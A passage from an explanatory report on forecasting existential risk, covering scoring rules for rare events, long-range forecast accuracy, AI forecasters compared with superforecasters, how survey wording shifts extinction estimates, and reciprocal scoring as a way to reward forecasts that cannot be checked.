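For comparison, the Brier rule gives a penalty of 0.02 for saying 60% when 70% is correct. That is an ordinary error in an election forecast, but its penalty is almost 15 times the penalty for underestimating the probability of a rare disaster eightfold. A person could therefore win a Brier-scored tournament while being a very poor judge of rare events.

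The log rule penalises the underestimate more heavily, but almost all of the penalty comes on the rare occasions when the event happens. Each time it does not happen, the forecaster who said 0.38% scores about 0.03 better than the one who said 3%. In a tournament of 38 such questions, the number the XPT has resolved, there would be nearly a one-in-three chance that none of the events happened, in which case the less accurate forecaster would win.

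These calculations assume that cases are independent, but real dangers rarely are. A hundred questions about AI in the same decade depend on the same technology and few companies, so they provide much less information than a hundred unrelated questions. Researchers can collect outcomes faster by studying more common events, but they then have to assume that skill at judging those events carries over to rare ones.

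### Forecasts over 25 years

Accuracy might also decline as the horizon lengthens. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his research for *Expert Political Judgment*. The predictions could not be fully resolved until 2022.

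Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession or a dispute between states. The researchers deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly but do change, and countries where change was conceivable, because including Iceland among the possible nuclear powers, for example, would have made everyone look skilful.

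India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Across both rounds of forecasts, five of the 42 questions about nuclear status and nine of the 40 about borders ended in a change within 25 years. The next table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. These scores are half the size of the Brier scores elsewhere in this report.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
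|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: no-change rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no-change rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy declined with time, but the forecasts still contained useful information after 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers an average 72% chance of becoming nuclear powers within 25 years, and the others 9%. The non-specialists' averages were 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they were not simply predicting new nuclear powers more often.

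Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and errors on those questions grew 2.5 times as fast with the forecast horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to build a bomb follows well-understood principles, whereas political science has no comparable account of when states break up. If they are right, the value of expertise over long periods depends on how well anyone understands the causes at work. The causes of asteroid impacts are well understood, but those of an AI takeover probably are not, because a takeover would depend on machines that do not yet exist and on how governments and companies respond to them.

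People also find it difficult to calculate how risk accumulates over long periods. If a risk is f in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century, and a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most participants who estimated a risk of at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than the formula requires. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

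The study's questions about nuclear war are the nearest to existential risk. In 1997 the participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war before 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower estimates, scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average log penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the non-specialists. The specialists' lead on this question depends on a single outcome, and nobody knows how close the world came to a different one. The two groups' estimates for 50 and 100 years were also almost the same, so trusting the group with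 the better record would hardly change the long-run estimate.

The researchers list serious weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, with only four proliferation specialists in 1988, and participants spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of forecasts were zeros, and estimates of 3% and 0.38% would both have been recorded as zero. The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some slow political changes over 25 years, but it could not have detected skill at distinguishing between tiny probabilities.

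Other evidence on long horizons is thinner. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of records from forecasting websites, found too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion. One likely factor is that people ask different kinds of question about next month and about the next decade. Old predictions by futurists are another possible source of evidence, but many were too vague to score, according to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* by the funder Open Philanthropy. Even precise predictions can become impossible to check if, for example, a government agency stops reliably measuring the quantity in question.

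### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a day, so they build a track record much faster than people. The main comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every question concerns an event that has not yet happened when the system answers, so it cannot have learned the outcome in training. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

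*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that language models were clearly behind superforecasters when the benchmark began. The gap had narrowed by October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, again on the scale from 0 to 1. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

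In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be quite common if they were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values of about 0.15. These tests don't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but the institute says that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead.

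Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated. Newer AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these facts are not in dispute. A reader of the institute's October 2025 results objected that the benchmark is unfair to AI systems, because it compares each one with the median of many superforecasters, and a median usually beats most of the people in it. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, which should settle Good Judgment's objection but not the reader's.

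There is also some doubt about what the market questions measure, because forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) tested the benchmark's entrants against those prices as of 11 August and found none that beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. High scores on these questions may therefore owe much to the judgement of the people who set the prices. Forecasters have no comparable price to rely on for extinction questions, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that humanity will end.

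The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. One of the four leads was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026 the professionals were still ahead of individual bots on the website's running leaderboard, but that leaderboard covers general-purpose models with a simple standard set-up, not the systems that companies build specially for forecasting.

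Specialised AI systems enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, the same system was 40th, and only two of the humans from the spring's top ten were there again. With so few questions, luck accounts for much of each ranking. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup and a 95% chance that one would win some cup before 2030.

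A later essay in Astral Codex Ten concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The claim that they equal them is better supported than the claim that they beat them, because the human baseline on ForecastBench is old and the cup had few questions. For an adviser, the price may matter as much as the ranking. One AI forecast for the July article took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

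### What these records leave untested

None of these contests tests long-range forecasts. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and the cup lasts a season. In principle, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1990, for example, and ask it about the decades that followed. Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows is not a substitute. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models asked to pretend they didn't know the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know.

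Rare events are just as poorly covered, and some of the methods that win tournaments may make AI systems worse at forecasting them. The same synthesis found that 38% of the winning bots in a contest in late 2025 limited how high or low their forecasts could go, and that these bots tended to score better than the other winners. Such limits make sense in a tournament because a bot that misreads one question and answers with near-certainty can lose a season's gains. But a system that never goes below 1% would give the same answer for a risk of 0.38% as for one of 0.01%. AIRO's 8.5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 has both problems, because it covers more than twenty years and concerns an event with hardly any precedent.

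AI systems could still help people judge existential risk in ways that depend less on these untested skills. They can gather historical frequencies, apply the formula for cumulative risk repeatedly and redo the same forecast under many assumptions. People could check each of these steps without waiting until 2100.

### Why forecasters underestimated AI progress

AI progress is the one subject relevant to existential risk on which forecasters have a long run of recent results, and Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. The essay cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) that year. Superforecasters may even have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About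 ForecastBench* records that in February 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat their benchmark score by 2028. Five months later, the institute announced a likely tie.

The essay describes two interpretations of this record, and experts disagree about which is right. Some think little has gone wrong. Good forecasters should expect one in twenty of their 5% forecasts to come true, and AI abilities tend to rise together, so the apparent string of failures may be a single piece of bad luck counted many times.

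The XPT's forecasts of four AI outcomes look much worse if the outcomes are treated as independent. In that case, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The outcomes were surely closely linked, since the same kinds of model produced all of them, so the figures that assume independence greatly overstate the failure. Even 1 in 43 is an uncomfortable result for the superforecasters, but it would not discredit their judgement on other subjects.

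Others think that the usual forecasting method misleads when applied to AI. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. That works where the future resembles the past. In AI, people who reasoned from a general theory have done better, particularly those who relied on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data. Tetlock's early research found that forecasters with one big theory were usually the least accurate, so AI would be an exception.

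Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after seeing the earlier underestimates, which supports the second interpretation. A single shared mistake in 2022 should have faded as people revised their views, and later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. However, most of the published examples come from people who were collecting failures, and their lists leave out predictions of AI progress that proved correct or too optimistic. A fair test would require choosing a broad set of AI questions in advance and counting the misses in both directions.

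The problem has no easy remedy for AI forecasters. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress does not work, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply for each. A government that used such a system to assess AI policy could therefore get a low estimate of danger just because the system underestimated the technology. Switching to another system would not help if both made the same mistake.

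But forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the chance that AI kills everyone. Even when XPT participants were told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was only a sixth of the AI specialists'. Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would probably raise their estimate, but most of the remaining disagreement is about what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them. The benchmark results provide almost no evidence on either point.

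## How much does the wording of a question change the estimate?

The largest reported effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. The organisers asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in a different format. They first saw ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament gives these medians:

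| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. A government would reorganise its work around the problem if it believed the first figure, but could reasonably ignore it if it believed the second.

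The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People who had just read about lightning and presidents may have taken the examples as a hint about what size of number to give, and both medians are only slightly longer odds than those of becoming president. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One blamed the examples, while another thought the odds format would have a similar effect without them, because people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. They discussed an experiment that could settle the matter by showing one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group only common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident.

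The format could matter because people may react differently to the same risk when it is expressed differently. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as lower when it appears as a percentage than when it appears as a number of cases, such as 5 in every 100. If "one in a thousand" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will have to give a much lower probability in the odds format to convey the same attitude. Neither median would then measure a belief that respondents held before they were asked.

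The lower figure is not obviously the better one. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of natural causes other than pathogens ending humanity by 2100 at 0.0043%, about 650 times the chance the graduates gave for all causes together when answering in odds. When asked when humanity would die out, the graduates gave a median answer of 2500. If they meant that extinction was as likely as not by then, and if the yearly risk is constant, this implies a risk of about 11% by 2100, roughly double their percentage answer and more than a million times their answer in odds.

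Nobody has reported the same experiment on superforecasters or domain experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction by a factor of a thousand, the estimate would become 1 in 100,000.

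### What AI researchers said when asked in different ways

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has tested the effect of wording more carefully by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2,778 researchers who answered in the autumn of 2023. Their opinions are three years old, but the effects of wording also appeared in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

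Three versions of one question concerned human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is close to the full definition of an existential catastrophe:

| What the researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

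The median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was twice as high when the question asked only about losing control of AI, even though that is just one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each choose a truthful description that suits them, either "more than half" or "fewer than two in five".

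Wording had an even larger effect on when researchers expected AI to surpass people. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to become that likely. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and after 34 in the fixed-date group. They gave the two groups equal weight in the combined estimate because they did not know which wording produced more accurate answers.

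Another pair of questions produced a gap of almost seventy years. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would outperform people at every *task*, but only by 2116 that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

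The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* goes a little too far in concluding from such differences that the experts were not thinking carefully. Each researcher saw only one version of the timing questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and some of the gap may come from researchers interpreting an ambiguous question differently. But a reader who sees only the headline number can't tell which interpretation produced it.

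Comparisons over time can still be valid despite these problems if the wording stays the same. The 2022 survey put the 50% date for tasks 37 years away. A year later, even the fixed-date group, which gave later dates than the other group, put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues could therefore conclude that opinion had changed, although they could not say which date was right.

The fixed-probability answers may well turn out closer to the truth, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. This would be weak evidence that the format is better, because a format that makes every date earlier will look accurate in any field that moves fast. The same format would look inaccurate for green hydrogen, which has moved slowly.

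### Small probabilities that grow when someone mentions them

Three psychological effects probably account for much of the sensitivity to wording. One is the tendency to give a tiny probability too much weight once a question has drawn attention to it. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w that people give to a probability p when they choose between gambles:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

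They estimated γ at about 0.69 for losses, which gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. A one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about 0.007%, roughly seventy times the actual probability, although this second figure is extrapolated far beyond the gambles they used to fit the formula. The formula describes choices rather than stated beliefs, so it can only suggest how much an estimate of extinction risk might be inflated.

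The effect can also reverse. People who learn about a rare event by making the same choice many times and watching what happens tend to act as though the event were less likely than it is, because most of them have not seen it happen very often. Extinction is an extreme case, since no one has experienced it and people know about its likelihood only from descriptions.

Asking for percentages may inflate small estimates further, because many people answer in whole numbers and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 but does not want to call it impossible may write 1%, overstating their belief a thousandfold. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) notes that the most common answer in its earlier work on Americans' expectations of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%. The median was about 15%, more than seven times the 2% that the XPT's college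 graduates gave for the same event, also as a percentage. Both the samples and the questions differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. A description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, and the judged probability is

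support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

Suppose "humanity dies out by 2100" has a support of 2 and "humanity survives" has a support of 98, so the judged probability of extinction is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. A questioner then describes the same event as "humanity dies out through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, AI or some other cause". Each cause brings its own evidence to mind, and if this raises the total support for extinction to 4, the judged probability rises to 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%. For the same reason, when people judge each cause separately, their answers often add up to more than their estimate for all causes together.

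Opinion polls show a similar effect. Rethink Priorities compared two ways of asking about possible causes of extinction. About 17% of respondents picked AI in polls that provided a list, while about 7% of Americans named it in answer to an open question. People could choose up to three items from the list, which accounts for some of the difference, but many who worry about AI when they see it listed evidently do not think of it by themselves. Support theory would also explain why AI researchers gave a higher probability to catastrophe from loss of control than to AI catastrophes in general, since "inability to control" suggests how a catastrophe could happen and "future AI advances" does not.

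In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters' estimates for the separate causes of extinction added up to less than half of their estimate for all causes. The list of causes was incomplete, so this does not refute the theory, but it is a reason not to correct existential-risk estimates by assuming that the parts are always too large.

### Ten years, a hundred years and five hundred

People often give much the same answer whatever period a question covers. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who estimates a 5% chance of extinction within 50 years should give 9.75% for 100 years (1 − 0.95²) and 40% for 500 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Answering 5% for all three periods implies a yearly risk about ten times higher in the 50-year answer than in the 500-year one. An analyst who asked about only one period would miss this inconsistency.

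The AI Impacts results may reflect this insensitivity, since the median was 5% both with a 100-year limit and with no limit. The two answers are compatible if nearly all the danger comes in the next century, as some researchers believe. A better check is to ask the same person about several periods. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2018 survey in which 395 people each estimated the chance of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. The analysis excluded anyone who had entered a percentage above 100, which suggests that some members of the public have trouble with the percentage format itself.

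Superforecasters seem to handle time much better. For extinction from natural causes other than pathogens, where the yearly risk should hardly change, their XPT medians were 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. Those dates were about 8, 28 and 78 years away, so the implied yearly risk is 0.00005% for the first two and 0.000055% for the last, which fits the formula almost exactly. People who could not tell small probabilities apart would be unlikely to produce such a series, although the estimates could all be too high or too low by the same factor.

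### Odds, frequencies and comparison events

Karger and colleagues (2022) called for answer formats that let people distinguish between very small risks. The simplest option is to replace percentages with odds or frequencies. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing figures in the form "1 in X". Some readers think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. The paper suggests giving the same figure in more than one format. A survey could apply this to respondents' own answers by showing anyone who types 1% that it means 1 in 100, then asking whether they want to change it.

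The effect of odds on estimates of extinction in the XPT experiment could come from the examples rather than the odds. Older research on frequencies had a similar problem. Several studies had found that people were less likely to commit the conjunction error (judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it) when they worked with frequencies. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure*, pointed out that those studies had also given people a definite group to count within. Neace and colleagues separated the two changes in five experiments and found that either frequencies or probabilities could reduce the error, and that frequencies did not make people reason better.

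Comparison events help people grasp how small one in ten million is, but they also give the survey writer a great deal of influence over the result. Ten examples between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100 would probably have produced quite different medians from ten that reached 1 in 10 million. One safeguard would be to show different lists to different groups and publish how much the answers differed. Another would be to ask for comparisons without numbers, such as whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a particular asteroid impact, and work out the probability afterwards.

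Karger and colleagues also want forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where rare events can happen often enough to learn from. The practice would have to be long, because in 100 rounds a forecaster would have a 90% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-thousand event, and might conclude that it never happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to "identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts", according to its post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Validation is needed because the odds experiment showed only that a format can change answers, not whether it makes them more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to ask about rare events whose true frequency they know and respondents do not, such as uncommon accidents or equipment failures, and see which format brings answers closer to that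 frequency. Even then, a format that works for events with thousands of past cases might not work for an event that has never happened.

### Asking for a date instead of a probability

A questioner can avoid tiny numbers by fixing a convenient probability and asking for the outcome that goes with it, as AI Impacts did with half of its respondents. The answer is called a quantile forecast. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared quantile forecasts with probability forecasts, using 1,147 people recruited online who took part in seven surveys. Participants answered the same two sets of six questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the format of each set reversed, so the formats can be compared within the same person. The study bears only indirectly on rare disasters because its questions concerned ordinary quantities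 on a continuous scale.

The XPT asked participants for the year of extinction as well as the risk by 2100. The median superforecaster named the year 15,000 and the median expert 6261. If each date marks a 50% chance of extinction and the yearly risk is constant, these answers imply a risk by 2100 of 0.4% for superforecasters and 1.3% for experts, lower than the 1% and 6% they gave directly. The lower figures don't necessarily reflect their beliefs better, because anyone who thinks this century is unusually dangerous would expect more of the risk to fall before 2100 than a constant rate allows. But the conversion shows how much of each group's direct estimate depends on that belief.

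### Splitting the question into steps

Another approach is to replace one tiny probability with several moderate ones, which people are far more used to judging. Carlsmith did this in his four-step estimate of the risk from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea, although it uses trees mainly to find informative questions.

A drawback of splitting the question into steps is that small errors multiply. If each of Carlsmith's four numbers were ten percentage points lower, his result would fall from 14% to 6%, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 25%. How someone divides the question also tends to push the answer in one direction. A list of steps that must all happen draws attention to where the chain could break, and every extra step can only lower the product. Listing separate routes to disaster instead draws attention to how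 it could happen and tends to raise the total, as support theory predicts. Two careful analysts who split the same risk differently could therefore end up further apart than when they started.

Researchers have tested some of these formats for accuracy on AI forecasters, whose answers are easy to collect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares many ways of putting a question to a language model. One version was "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" Others included instructions not to favour round numbers, or to divide the time before the deadline into intervals, estimate each one and combine the results. Most changes made little difference to accuracy, though references to base rates helped slightly. These were ordinary forecasting questions, and the frequency version would suit extinction poorly because there are no hundred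 similar cases. A model that answered it in whole numbers also could not give an estimate between zero and 1%.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

An organiser can check each forecaster's answers against the laws of probability without knowing any outcomes. The risk over a longer period cannot be lower than the risk over a shorter period within it, extinction cannot be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the probabilities of causes that cannot occur together must add up to the probability that any of them occurs. If answers conflict, the organiser can show the forecaster the conflict and let them decide which number to change. This is better than correcting the numbers automatically, because an inconsistency does not show which answer was wrong.

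Some evidence links consistency with accuracy. In the 25-year study of nuclear proliferation, the specialists were both more consistent over time and more accurate than the others, although this may only be because they knew more about both the subject and the arithmetic. Consistency alone doesn't show that estimates of existential risk are accurate. The superforecasters' figures for natural causes would scale with time just as well if they were all a hundred times too high, and someone who answered zero to every question would pass all the consistency checks.

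## Can forecasters be rewarded for accuracy on questions nobody can check?

Consistency checks catch careless arithmetic, but they give forecasters no reason to research a question about 2100. In an ordinary tournament, forecasters have a reason to do the research because they will be scored when the question resolves. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards them for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, so organisers can calculate scores within days. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory and reports two studies of the method, and the XPT used a version of it a year later.

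### How the method works

Suppose an organiser wants to know the chance that an engineered pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. She recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them at random into two teams that cannot communicate. Each team researches and discusses the question, and each member submits a forecast. That same week, the organiser tells each forecaster how close they came to the other team's median and pays them accordingly. If Team B's median is 0.9%, a member of Team A who said 0.8% missed by 0.1 percentage points, and one who said 3% missed by 2.1.

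If a forecaster knows only that the other team is skilled and trying to be accurate, her best guess at its answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the stable Schelling point, the answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes criticized investors by comparing the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what others will expect others to pick. Reciprocal scoring uses the same kind of contest but admits only people with a record of accuracy, in the hope that they will expect one another to be accurate.

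Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each respondent to answer a question and predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it proves more common than people predicted. If 20% of a panel put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 5%, but the panel typically predicted that 10% would, that answer earns ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each respondent should expect an honest answer to score best. Someone with a minority view can therefore do well by stating it, whereas under reciprocal scoring she does well only by predicting the majority. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys, but their honest answers could still be wrong.

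### Three forecasters and a lazy answer

An obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that forecasters can match one another without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this in their 2022 paper with a game in which Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They cannot see one another's answers, and they win a prize only if all three match. An answer of 0 takes no work, 100 million takes a quick web search, and 500 million takes serious modelling.

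If all three answer 0, they are in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. If Bob alone switched to 500 million, the answers would no longer match and he would lose the prize. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for all three to answer 100 million, or for all three to answer 500 million. The payment rule does not favour the careful answer over the lazy one, which takes less work.

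Two further assumptions are meant to remove the lazy equilibria. The first is that Anna always does the work, and the others know that at least one person in the group does. The second is that everyone believes all who do the work will arrive at the same answer, which economists call a common prior. Bob and Charlie can no longer win with 0 or 100 million, because their answers would not match Anna's, so the paper concludes that 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

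This conclusion needs a slightly stronger assumption than the paper makes. If Charlie answers 0, Bob loses whatever he does, so he has no reason to work either. Shirking by both is therefore still an equilibrium unless each trusts the other to try for the prize. The problem is larger when organisers pay people for matching a team's median, because one diligent person cannot move the median of a dozen. If everyone expects the other eleven to answer 0, answering 0 pays best. Forecasters must therefore believe that most of the other team is diligent, a stronger assumption but a reasonable one about people chosen for their track records.

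The assumption of a common prior is harder to defend for existential risk, because the XPT's experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months and their estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of six.

### What the model predicts about honesty and effort

Both papers also describe a forecaster whose satisfaction U depends on the truth, the prize and the work:

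U = −a(f − t)² − p(f − m)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, t is the best possible forecast (which nobody knows) and m is the average of the other forecasters' answers. The weight a measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and p is the size of the prize for agreeing with the others. Effort e has a cost C(e) and gives her an estimate that is right on average, with a variance of 1/e. The model uses the average for simplicity, but real tournaments use the median so that a few extreme answers do not distort the target.

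She does best by reporting a weighted average of two guesses:

f = [a × (her estimate of t) + p × (her estimate of m)] ÷ (a + p)

If she has no reason to think the others are biased, her own research is her best guide to both, so she reports what she believes. Suppose a is 1, p is 3 and her research suggests 4%. If she expects the others to average 4% too, she reports 4%. If she thinks they are complacent and will average 1%, she reports 1.75%. A bigger prize would move her report closer to 1%.

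In the model, a bigger prize also leads a forecaster to work more. In a large group of honest forecasters, her expected loss from inaccuracy is (a + p)/e, so raising p makes each hour of research more valuable to her. If every hour is equally burdensome to her, quadrupling a + p doubles the effort she chooses and halves the variance of her error. Without reciprocal scoring, p is zero and organisers must rely on her own interest in the truth.

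Forecasters report honestly in this model partly because they start with no information in common. But people who study existential risk have usually read the same few published estimates. Suppose a published estimate and a forecaster's own research deserve equal weight, with a and p as before. If everyone reasons the same way, the model implies that each forecaster does best by giving 80% weight to the published estimate and only 20% to her own research, because the published estimate is a better guide to what the others will report. The two teams would then agree closely, mainly because they had read the same estimate.

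### The 2021 experiments

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and new COVID-19 cases in India. They gave five values for each quantity. They judged that the result had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest value and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

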